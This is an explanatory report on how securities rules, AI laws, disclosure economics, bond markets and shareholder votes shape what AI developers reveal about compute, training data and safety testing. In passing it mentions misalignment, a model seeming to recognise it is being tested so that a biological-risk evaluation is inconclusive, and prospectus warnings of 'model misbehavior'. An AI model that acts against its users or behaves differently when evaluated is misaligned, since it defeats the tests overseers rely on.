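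Item 303 requires managers to discuss the company's results and finances, including major spending commitments and known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. It is the best SEC rule for learning about compute. A company would normally disclose the dollar value of a ten-year contract for data-centre capacity, but not the number of chips or the training compute of a particular model. Item 303 does not specifically call for safety data.

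The SEC has declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on materiality instead. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee, which had found companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it and, where material, report how they use it and what effects it has. These disclosures would make filings easier to compare but would not directly answer investors' questions about training data.

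Experience with cybersecurity offers some support for both sides. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began including the warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. New guidance on AI could have the same effect if it only encouraged companies to mention the subject. A requirement to report specific facts would be harder to satisfy with standard wording.

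*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that companies already use a great deal of standard wording about AI. The study searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, though a mention could be as short as one sentence. A random check of 385 found only two false matches.

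The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. On average, a filing contained 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition, five on risks to society and two on reputation. None mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, job losses from AI or the environmental harm AI does. The technology companies tended to attribute risks to misuse by others and seldom to how they had built their own systems. The sample was small but included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers did not measure standard wording systematically.

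Filings also change little after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk factors with a specific reference to the technology or harm involved. Companies reported 33 incidents themselves. A company that still describes a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred may mislead investors, which can create a legal problem.

The SEC has been more active against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, a practice that its former chair Gary Gensler called "AI washing". In January 2025 it charged Presto Automation with making misleading statements about its drive-through ordering system, which relied heavily on human workers. Shareholders have also sued companies for not properly disclosing AI risks. Such cases give investors more reason to believe what developers say about their models, but they do not require developers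 to disclose more, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that a vague statement is safer than a precise one.

### International and European standards

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes reporting standards that countries can choose to adopt, though the United States has not. The standards use financial materiality, so companies report sustainability risks that could reasonably be expected to affect their own prospects. Companies that follow the standards must also consider the more detailed industry guidance written by the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), whose work the ISSB took over. SASB's guidance for software companies covers energy and water use and the use of customers' data for secondary purposes. This would help an investor worried about power supplies or privacy, but the guidance does not cover training compute, copyright in training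 data or tests for dangerous capabilities.

The EU's sustainability reporting rules use double materiality, so harm to the public can count as material even if it doesn't affect the company's finances. None of the ten topics in the European standards specifically addresses AI. A company could report harm from a chatbot under the consumer topic, or job losses under a workforce topic, but it decides for itself which impacts are material. In 2026 the EU limited the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. The largest AI developers are big enough to exceed such thresholds, but the rules cover non-European groups only if they have substantial sales in the EU.

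The OECD runs the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework specifically for AI, and invites organisations to publish reports on how they manage AI risks. Participation is voluntary, and 24 organisations took part in the first round. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that even the revised version of May 2026 has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk.

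Saeri and colleagues examined what large companies around the world disclose when there is no common standard. They took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including annual reports and AI policies, for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. Language models did the initial classification, and people checked it. The researchers invited companies to correct any errors, but only 16 replied.

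Thirty-two percent of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval: 54 to 70 percent). These figures include mining companies and food manufacturers, for which AI may be a minor concern, so they are weak evidence about AI developers.

The 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100 acknowledged eight risks on average, compared with three for the whole group. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, where AI systems act against the goals of their designers or users. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe 272 AI risk experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the 100 companies acknowledged that competition between developers could lead them to release unsafe systems, a risk the experts ranked among the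 most severe.

The experts judged harm to the world, while the companies wrote mostly for investors, so some mismatch is to be expected. It is harder to explain why 11 of the 13 developers said nothing about misalignment, since a model that disobeys its users would also be bad for business.

### Laws that apply to listed and private developers

Some newer AI laws depend on what a company builds and have nothing to do with whether its shares trade.

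The European Commission has written a template for the training-content summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. Developers use it to list the main public datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. They need only describe licensed data in general terms. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

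This is the closest any of these rules comes to answering the pension fund's question. The fund could check whether a newspaper that often sues appears among the domains, but it would still have to estimate the cost of a claim without knowing which articles the developer copied, what the developer paid for licences or how strong its legal defence is. The Act also requires developers to record training compute in technical documents for regulators, but developers need not publish these documents.

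California's SB 53, a safety law in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, though most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth $1.5 trillion, but a false safety statement could also expose a listed developer to shareholder claims.

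Both laws keep much of the information about incidents from investors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a California state agency, and those with the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but neither set of reports is public.

The table shows which of the data that investors want each set of rules covers.

| Rules | Who must comply | Compute | Training data | Safety data |
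|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 105 | US listed companies | Supply risks, if material | Legal risks, if material | Risks, but not test results |
| SEC Item 303 | US listed companies | Spending and major commitments | Licence costs, if material | Only financial effects |
| ISSB and SASB | Companies in countries that adopt the standards, and volunteers | Energy and water use | Some uses of customer data | No model tests |
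| EU sustainability reporting | Large companies, listed or private | Energy and water use, if material | Privacy, if material | Harm to people, if the company considers it material |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | For regulators only | Public summary | Serious incidents, for regulators only |
| California SB 53 | Developers above the compute threshold | No figure | Nothing | Public framework and risk summaries; incidents for the state only |

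### Evidence from mine safety

Evidence from US mines suggests that investors may have reason to want safety information in financial filings even when it is already public, as the safety summaries published under SB 53 are.

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published all of this on its website, usually within a day of an inspection, but few people saw it there. In 2015 the site ranked 54,506th among US websites.

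Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the disclosure rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent at the registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent, but labour productivity also fell by about 0.9 percent.

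Public anger over the disaster might have put more pressure on listed owners than on private ones, even without the new rule. To test for this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Mines with listed owners and mines with private owners responded to it in the same way. The two groups had also followed similar trends in the decade before 2010, which makes it more likely that the filings caused the difference.

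Investors seem to have been part of the reason. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41 percent around the filing of an 8-K about an imminent danger order. Mutual funds also cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Funds committed to socially responsible investing sold the most. Climate reporting is a second example. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers once they had to disclose them in their annual reports.

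A similar rule for AI could require listed developers to repeat their SB 53 summaries in the 10-K and to report serious incidents on Form 8-K. But the mine owners reported the findings of government inspectors, who visit every underground mine at least four times a year and apply the same regulations at each. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and write their own summaries, so investors could not yet compare them the way they could compare mines by their citations.

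## Pricing: when silence costs a company money

Investors could compare mine owners because government inspectors had already recorded the hazards. But most of what investors want to know about AI models is known only to the companies that built them. According to one argument from economics, investors can get this information without a new law by assuming that a silent company has something to hide and paying less for its shares.

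*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument for sellers of goods. Grossman imagines a box that may hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he promises "at least six apples", a careful buyer will conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer will assume the box is empty.

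Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". A pension fund that adopted it would assume that a developer that said its training data "include licensed material" had licensed almost nothing.

### Why only the worst company should stay silent

The argument needs six premises:

1. The company knows the answer to the investors' question.
2. Investors know that it knows.
3. It can prove what it says, and it cannot get away with lying.
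4. Answering costs it nothing.
5. Investors agree on which answers are good, and draw the right conclusion from silence.
6. The company wants a high share price now.

Suppose five AI developers differ only in the copyright claims they face over their training data, which investors can't see. After accounting for those claims, the companies are worth $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. Investors know the five values but not which company has which, so they pay the average for any company that stays silent.

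| Step | Values of the silent companies ($ billion) | Price of a silent company | Who speaks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | $60 billion | The best company, which gains $40 billion |
| 2 | 80, 60, 40, 20 | $50 billion | The $80 billion company, which gains $30 billion |
| 3 | 60, 40, 20 | $40 billion | The $60 billion company, which gains $20 billion |
| 4 | 40, 20 | $30 billion | The $40 billion company, which gains $10 billion |
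| 5 | 20 | $20 billion | Nobody |

Only the worst company is left silent, and investors can infer its value from that silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It does not depend on the particular numbers, because in any group of silent companies with different values, at least one is worth more than the average and would do better to disclose. Grossman shows that even a monopolist would disclose everything, because buyers can compare what he said with what he could have said.

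If all six premises held, a law against lying would make a disclosure requirement unnecessary. But AI developers withhold information, especially about training data and training compute, so at least one premise must be wrong.

### When disclosure has a cost

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the fourth premise in 1983. Disclosure can be expensive because the company has to pay someone to verify the information, or because a competitor, regulator or litigant can use it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the present value of the company's cash flows.

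*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, gives a simple version of Verrecchia's model. In it, companies' values are spread evenly between zero and $100 billion, and disclosure costs each company an amount c. Investors price a company worth x at x − c if it discloses, and at the average value of all silent companies if it doesn't.

Let T be the value at which a company does equally well either way. Every company worth less than T stays silent. Because their values lie evenly between zero and T, their average is T/2. So the company at the threshold satisfies:

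T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

If disclosure costs $10 billion, companies worth less than $20 billion stay silent, and investors pay $10 billion for each of them. A company worth $25 billion gets $15 billion after paying to disclose, so it discloses. A company worth $15 billion would get only $5 billion, so it stays silent and takes the $10 billion. A company worth exactly $20 billion gets $10 billion either way. If disclosure costs $50 billion or more, no company has a reason to disclose, because even the most valuable company would get no more than the $50 billion average.

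The same calculation works for one part of a company's value. Suppose investors think that the condition of a developer's training data could add anything from zero to $30 billion to its value, and that publishing the details would cost the developer $5 billion in extra lawsuits. Developers whose data add less than $10 billion would stay silent. If the extra lawsuits would cost $15 billion, every developer would stay silent.

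Smith notes that a common criticism of the model is its assumption that every company faces the same cost of disclosure. A developer that used pirated books has much more to fear from copyright owners than one that licensed everything. If the cost in the first example instead falls steadily from $20 billion for the worst company to zero for the best, the average is still $10 billion. But the threshold for disclosure rises from $20 billion to about $28.6 billion, because companies near the bottom now face above-average costs. The threat of lawsuits therefore does most to keep companies silent when their investors have the most reason to worry.

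Companies as a group would also prefer that none of them disclosed. Their average price before disclosure costs is $50 billion whether or not they disclose. When disclosure costs $10 billion, four-fifths of them disclose, which reduces the average across all companies by $8 billion. Developers may therefore welcome an industry custom of saying little, even though the best of them would gain by breaking it.

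Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full disclosure can survive despite a cost of disclosing, if very large losses are common enough. Investors then assume something so bad about a silent company that it does better to disclose, even after bearing the cost. This might apply to a developer whose unpublished tests could point to a disaster, but only if investors took that possibility seriously when pricing its shares.

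### When the company may not have the answer

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that competitors could not use. His explanation drops the first two premises by assuming that some companies lack the information and cannot prove that they lack it. A company with bad news can then stay silent and hope investors believe it lacks the information too.

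Suppose again that values lie evenly between zero and 100, and that a company has an even chance of not having the information. Companies without it must stay silent, and their average value is 50. Companies that do have it stay silent if they are worth less than T. A fraction T/100 of the informed companies fall below that threshold, with an average value of T/2. The price of silence is the average across both groups, and a company at the threshold must be worth exactly that price:

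T = [½ × 50 + ½ × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [½ + ½ × (T/100)]

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is T = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

To check this, imagine 1,000 companies. About 500 have no information, so they stay silent, and they are worth 50 on average. Of the other 500, about 207 stay silent because they are worth less than 41.4, and their average is 20.7. The average for all 707 silent companies is (500 × 50 + 207 × 20.7) ÷ 707, which is 41.4. A company that knows it is worth 10 can therefore sell for about four times its value by staying silent.

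In this example, if p is the chance that a company does not have the information, the threshold is 100 × √p ÷ (1 + √p). The table shows how the threshold changes with p.

| Chance that the company has no answer | Informed companies stay silent if worth less than |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 41.4 |
| 25 percent | 33.3 |
| 10 percent | 24.0 |
| 1 percent | 9.1 |

Investors can therefore put pressure on a company just by finding out that it has the information. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who may learn whether a company has received information, and finds that the more likely they are to learn this, the less the company withholds. When the pension fund asks a developer whether it keeps a record of its data sources, a "yes" makes later silence about the contents look worse. A legal duty to keep records has a similar effect, because a developer that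 must document its training compute for EU regulators can hardly claim not to know the figure.

Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation for the threshold when both obstacles are present. If a company has an even chance of having no information and disclosure costs 10, the threshold is about 51.8, so more than half of the informed companies stay silent.

Managers disclose bad news more often than either model implies. Bertomeu and colleagues found that managers' earnings forecasts contain many negative surprises, which a model with one fixed, known cost rules out. They explain this by letting the cost vary between companies in ways investors cannot see. Smith offers other reasons, which concern the sixth premise. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or fear that shareholders will sue if they withhold bad news, and so accept a lower share price today.

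### Compute, training data and safety data compared

The premises fail for different reasons depending on what investors ask about.

| Premise | Compute | Training data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company know? | Yes, from bills and system logs | Sometimes only in part | Only what it has tested |
| Can it prove its answer? | Spending, through its auditor; FLOP, with more difficulty | Licences, but hardly the absence of pirated works | Only if outsiders can check the tests |
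| Who else could use the answer? | Rivals and chip suppliers | Copyright owners and rivals | Attackers, regulators and litigants |
| Do investors agree on what is good news? | No | Mostly | In extreme cases |

Developers know how much computing they use and can prove at least what they paid for it, but investors disagree about what the number means. Dutta and Trueman (2002) studied managers who can credibly disclose a fact but not its implications for the company's value, and so can't be sure how investors will interpret it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Anthropic's prospectus reported that computing for training and running its models cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. One investor might see a company preparing for rapid growth. Another might notice that the cost exceeded its revenue of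 about $4.6 billion. If investors can't agree whether a high figure is good or bad, they can't assume the worst about a developer that doesn't disclose one.

Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. A developer that has found a much cheaper way to train models may gain by announcing the saving, as long as it keeps the method secret. But if it has found that recordings of people using spreadsheets greatly improve its models, it would do better to say nothing, because rivals could buy similar recordings. Companies that must file contracts with the SEC often redact parts of them, and Smith cites this as evidence that they withhold information they clearly have.

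Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, consider cases where the more a company knows that investors do not, the more it may cost the company to tell them. The exact mix of data behind a leading model is a good example, because both investors and every other developer would learn a lot from it.

Both of the main obstacles to disclosure apply to training data. Publishing a list of sources could hurt the company by helping copyright owners sue, which fits Verrecchia's model, and the company may never have compiled a list, which fits Dye's. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a licence from a newspaper, but would find it much harder to confirm that trillions of words contain no pirated books. The fund could still ask for information that is easy to check, such as which licences the developer holds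 and when they expire.

A company can choose which safety results to show. Milgrom also considers a seller who has many pieces of evidence and a buyer who has time for only a few. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer ran 40 tests and published five, investors should assume the other 35 went no better than the weakest of the five. But they usually don't know there were 40, and results from different tests can seldom be compared on one scale.

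*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so when the seller is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. A developer's test of its model for biological weapons risk could easily be inconclusive, for example if the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

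Security concerns also make silence weaker evidence of a bad result, because they give careful developers a reason to withhold some results. Bertomeu and colleagues find that greater uncertainty about disclosure costs makes companies less likely to disclose when those costs are low or companies' values vary widely. An outside evaluator would reduce that uncertainty by confirming that a developer had withheld only technical details of its safeguards.

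Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes Verrecchia's later finding that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. A test that every developer runs the same way would therefore put more pressure on a silent company than a general request for safety information.

### How disclosure could lower the cost of equity

In the models above, disclosure determines which companies get a high or low price. It does not raise the average price, because investors already pay the right amount for companies as a group. According to a separate argument, disclosure can also lead shareholders to accept a lower return. That return is the company's cost of equity, and lowering it raises the share price for the same expected profits.

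If investors expect a company to earn $60 billion a year for its shareholders indefinitely, and they require a return of 8 percent, they will pay $60 billion ÷ 0.08, or $750 billion. If they require 8.25 percent because they cannot judge the company's training data, they will pay about $727 billion. Secrecy would cost existing shareholders roughly $23 billion, even though investors expect the company to earn the same amount.

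Investors might require the extra return because they dislike uncertainty. They might also fear trading with people who know more than they do. A company engineer who has seen poor safety results could sell shares before the results become public, so outside buyers will protect themselves by paying less.

The main objection is that investors can diversify. A pension fund with hundreds of holdings will overestimate some and underestimate others, so its mistakes should largely cancel out and it should not charge for them. The objection is weaker for AI developers, because a few of them make up a large part of many stock indexes and a court ruling on training data could affect them all at once.

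Evidence from ordinary financial disclosure gives the argument some support. In 1997 the accounting researcher Christine Botosan compared how much information 122 US manufacturers volunteered in their annual reports. Among companies that few analysts followed, each extra point on her disclosure score was associated with a cost of equity about 0.28 percentage points lower. She found no such link among companies with many analysts. Dozens of analysts follow Alphabet and Microsoft, so her result gives little reason to expect either to save much by publishing more.

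Companies that disclose more may differ in other ways, so comparisons like Botosan's cannot prove cause and effect. A 1964 US law allows a better test because it extended disclosure rules to large companies that traded outside the stock exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen reported in 2006 that shares of the most affected companies rose 11.5 to 22.1 percent relative to those of unaffected listed companies between the law's proposal and its start. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of insiders. Many of those companies had published far less about their finances than any listed company does today, so a few extra facts about an AI model would probably have a smaller effect.

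Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes a study in which companies that disclosed AI initiatives later had faster growth in sales and employment, but also more volatile share prices. Disclosure may not have caused the volatility, since a company investing heavily in AI will probably both disclose more about it and have a less certain future.

### Bonds, loans and credit ratings

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about bad news. Both can lose money if a court judgment ruins a developer, but if its next model is a huge success, shareholders may double their money while lenders receive the same interest. A lender therefore gains little if unpublished information turns out to be good.

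Investors price a bond's risk through its spread, the extra yield it pays over a government bond of similar maturity. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of default each year and lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if it defaulted. They need a spread of at least 0.6 percentage points to break even. If they cannot rule out a very large copyright judgment and raise their estimate of the chance of default to 1.5 percent, the break-even spread rises to 0.9 points. On $30 billion of debt, the difference costs the company $90 million a year.

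Credit ratings can increase the cost of silence, because many funds are allowed to buy only bonds rated investment grade. A downgrade below that grade can force them to sell and raise the company's spread. But an agency can study confidential documents if it agrees not to publish them. A developer could reassure the agency about a lawsuit, receive a good rating and borrow cheaply, while its shareholders learned only the rating.

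The accounting researcher Partha Sengupta found in 1998 that US companies paid less interest on new debt when analysts rated their disclosure highly. As with the cost of equity, the reason may be that well-run companies are better at both disclosing and repaying.

Lenders to data centres are already pricing AI risk. In October 2025 Meta issued $30 billion of its own bonds, and the longest paid about 1.1 percentage points more than US government debt. The same month, a separate company that finances Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana sold about $27 billion of bonds that paid about 2.25 points more than government debt. The difference between the two rates comes to roughly $310 million a year on $27 billion.

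Buyers of the Hyperion bonds demanded a higher yield because they depend on Meta's lease and related guarantees, cannot resell the bonds as easily, and have to consider what the building would be worth if Meta left. These risks give them good reason to ask about power supply, chips and the length of the lease. They have much less reason to ask whether Meta's latest model passed its safety tests, so this market is more likely to lead to disclosures about compute than about safety.

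### Share prices and AI news

Share prices after AI incidents provide the most direct evidence on whether silence about AI costs a company money. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to these incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, or companies that disclose risks may also manage them better, so investors expect less damage.

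The result counts against the theory of extreme scepticism. If investors had already assumed the worst about silent companies, an incident at one should not surprise them more than an incident at a company that gave a warning. The larger reaction at silent companies suggests that many investors treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, and lower the price only once they have evidence of harm.

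Investors may also have learned to ignore much of what companies disclose. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. In 2025, 41.2 percent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 percent included anything substantive about it. From 2020 onward, only seven reports disclosed actual harm. Comparing the share prices of companies that mention AI risk with those of companies that don't would therefore mostly measure the effect of standard wording.

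Investors can react badly to voluntary disclosure even when it contains no obvious bad news. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Over a three-day window, share prices fell by an average of 0.176 percent relative to their expected level. For a company worth €100 billion, that is €176 million. The fall is small, but it gives cautious managers a reason to disclose less. It reflects what investors thought of the companies' plans, so it does not show how they would respond to test results or a list of data sources.

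Other research shows that share prices respond to AI news in general. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) shows that companies whose shares move closely with AI stocks earned higher returns than companies whose shares do not. The gap was wider around major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But an important part of it built up between releases, so investors also respond to information that arrives gradually.

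*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share prices around Anthropic-related news in early 2026, when Anthropic was still private. Around one event on 24 February, trading roughly doubled both among service vendors and in a control group. Prices fell most sharply at companies whose revenue was most directly threatened by faster software modernization. The analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that investors work out which companies AI news affects. It also means that information from a private developer can move the shares of listed companies.

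There are only a few large AI developers, so each one's news is likely to affect the others, which makes the effect of any single disclosure harder to measure. Researchers usually compare a company's return with that of its industry. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. If Intel fell by 5 percent and AMD's gain helped lift the industry index by 1 percent, the comparison would put the damage to Intel at 6 percent.

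None of these studies measures how much withholding information about compute, training data or safety lowers an AI developer's share price or raises the interest rate it pays.

Anthropic's listing shows how hard it is to tell from one case whether investors reward disclosure. Risks took up 80 of the 261 pages in its prospectus, and the Los Angeles Times quoted Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research on what "model misbehavior" could mean for the company's ability to grow. Anthropic still sold its shares above its proposed price range. Investors may have valued its frankness, or they may have been so keen on its growth that they would have paid the same if it had disclosed fewer risks.

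### Falls caused by bad news and by missing news

When a share price falls after a story about AI, investors are usually reacting to bad news rather than punishing secrecy. Even the fall in mine owners' share prices followed a report of a serious hazard.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion if it trained its models only on material it was entitled to use, and $80 billion if it used pirated books. Investors think the two are equally likely, so they value it at $90 billion. If the developer admits to using pirated books, the price falls to $80 billion. The $10 billion loss comes from its use of the books, and keeping quiet would have delayed it.

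Suppose the developer's competitors publish their data sources and it refuses to. Investors now put the chance that it used pirated books at four in five, and the price falls from $90 billion to 0.8 × $80 billion + 0.2 × $100 billion, or $84 billion. The $6 billion loss comes from the developer's failure to disclose. A developer with clean data can reverse the loss by publishing its sources, which would raise the price to $100 billion. A developer that used pirated books would lose another $4 billion by publishing, so it has an incentive to stay silent.

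The price can also fall without investors becoming more pessimistic. They might still think the odds are even, but pay only $88 billion because they dislike the uncertainty. Even bad news would remove this discount for uncertainty, because investors would then know the outcome.

To measure the cost of silence, researchers need a moment when investors learn that a company is withholding something and learn little else. This could happen when a developer stops publishing a regular safety figure, as long as it doesn't announce its financial results the same day. Researchers could also track the share price when a silent company finally answers. If the answer is reassuring and the price rises, investors had probably been valuing the shares lower because of the silence.

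The training-content summaries due under the EU's AI Act by August 2027 may help test whether silence lowers a company's share price, because some listed developers have said much less about their data than others. If a company's shares rose after it published an unremarkable summary, that would suggest investors had expected worse. For the largest companies, the effect could be too small to detect. A $20 billion change in expected copyright costs would be less than 1 percent of Alphabet's market value, and its shares often move by more than that in a day.

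## Votes on AI disclosure and what they show

A vote is easier to interpret than a share price, because the shareholder's request, the board's reply and the count are all public.

Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) covers Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, whose shareholders voted on more than 175 proposals in five years. In 2026 the number of AI proposals reached double figures for the first time, and none came close to passing. The two requests that deal most directly with what investors want to know concern training data and the effect of data centres on emissions.

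### The request about training data

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative US advocacy group, asked Meta and Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026 to each publish a yearly report on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in their AI, including risks to the public. The report would also describe how the company reduces those risks and how it checks whether its efforts work. The group's examples of such data are personal information collected online, copyrighted works and commercial information that users enter.

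The company could leave out anything proprietary or legally privileged. Privilege protects confidential dealings with lawyers, so it would probably cover the company's own estimate of what copyright claims might cost, which is the figure the pension fund most wants. The company could also comply without naming any datasets.

Both boards recommended voting against the request. Meta (2026) told shareholders that it trains its models on publicly available information, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's chats with its AI. It said this excludes private messages with friends and family, unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. The board said that its audit and privacy committee already oversees the use of data in AI, and that a report would not benefit shareholders.

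Alphabet (2026) gave more useful information when its board said that the company keeps an "auditable system of record" for its models and applications, which tracks where data came from and how the company uses it. The pension fund therefore knows that a record exists, which by Dye's reasoning makes silence about its contents look worse. But the board did not offer to publish any of the record.

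Neither reply mentions copyright. Alphabet's board came closest when it described controls that let website publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI training. These controls may prevent some future disputes, but they don't help investors find out what data earlier models were trained on.

The request received 10.2 percent of the vote at Meta in 2026, up from 9.9 percent, and 12.3 percent at Alphabet, down from 12.4 percent. At Microsoft, an almost identical request received 13.4 percent in December 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).

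### The request about data centres

Amazon's shareholders voted on whether the company should report how data centres and AI will affect its ability to meet its existing targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The proposal received 20.1 percent of the vote in 2025 and 18.4 percent in 2026. The 2026 result was the highest for any AI proposal at the three companies that year.

Trillium Asset Management's climate proposal at Alphabet was similar. According to *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*, a page from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, Trillium asked Alphabet to explain how it will meet its climate commitments given the energy demand from AI and the data centres it plans to build. To answer properly, a company would have to forecast its electricity use, which depends on how many chips it expects to run. Investors could compare that forecast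 with the company's spending plans, but the forecast would not reveal any model's training compute.

Amazon's board opposed the request in both years. Alphabet's board told Trillium that the company's environmental reporting already covers its climate plans and progress, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings. That is a reasonable answer for past emissions, but Trillium was asking about data centres Alphabet has not yet built.

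### Removing the founders' votes

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold dual-class shares with ten votes each. They control 60.8 percent of the voting power at Meta and 52.9 percent at Alphabet, according to Glass Lewis, so the official results mostly reflect what the founders want. To estimate independent support, analysts usually assume that the founders voted as the board recommended and then remove their votes:

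Independent support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes cast − founders' votes)

If Mark Zuckerberg used all his votes against the data request at Meta's 2026 meeting, about 30 percent of the other votes represented there supported it. Of every 100 Meta votes, about 92 were represented, and 10.2 percent of those, or 9.4 votes, were in favour. Zuckerberg has 60.8 of the 100, which leaves 92 − 60.8 = 31.2 for everyone else, and 9.4 ÷ 31.2 is about 30 percent. The same calculation for Alphabet gives 11.3 ÷ 39.1, or about 29 percent.

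Both figures are slightly too low, because the 92 votes include some that nobody cast on this request. If a client gives no instructions, a broker can vote the client's shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 213 million of these broker non-votes. Without them and Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, 1.55 billion votes remain, of which 504 million (32.5 percent) favoured the request.

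| Votes removed | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| None (official result) | 10.2 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Founders' votes, assuming 92 percent turnout | 30 percent | 29 percent |
| Founders' votes and broker non-votes | 32.5 percent | 31 percent |
| All ten-vote shares and broker non-votes | 32.6 percent | 37.6 percent |

The last two rows count abstentions in the total. *Meta AGM Results*, a corporate governance newsletter's analysis, excludes them and reports 32.9 percent for Meta.

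Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares, so also removing the rest barely changes the estimate. At Alphabet, people other than the two founders hold about a tenth of the ten-vote shares, and also removing those raises the estimate by more than six percentage points.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this method conservative, but for shareholder proposals it gives the highest level of support among ordinary shareholders that the totals allow. Actual support would be lower if some owners of ten-vote shares did not vote, because ordinary shareholders would then have cast more of the votes against, or if some voted in favour, because ordinary shareholders would then have cast fewer of the votes in favour. If every ten-vote shareholder except the founders backed the data request, support among ordinary shareholders would be only about 16 percent. That is very unlikely because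 some of those shares belong to other directors and executives, but it shows how much the result depends on how these shareholders voted, which is not visible in the totals.

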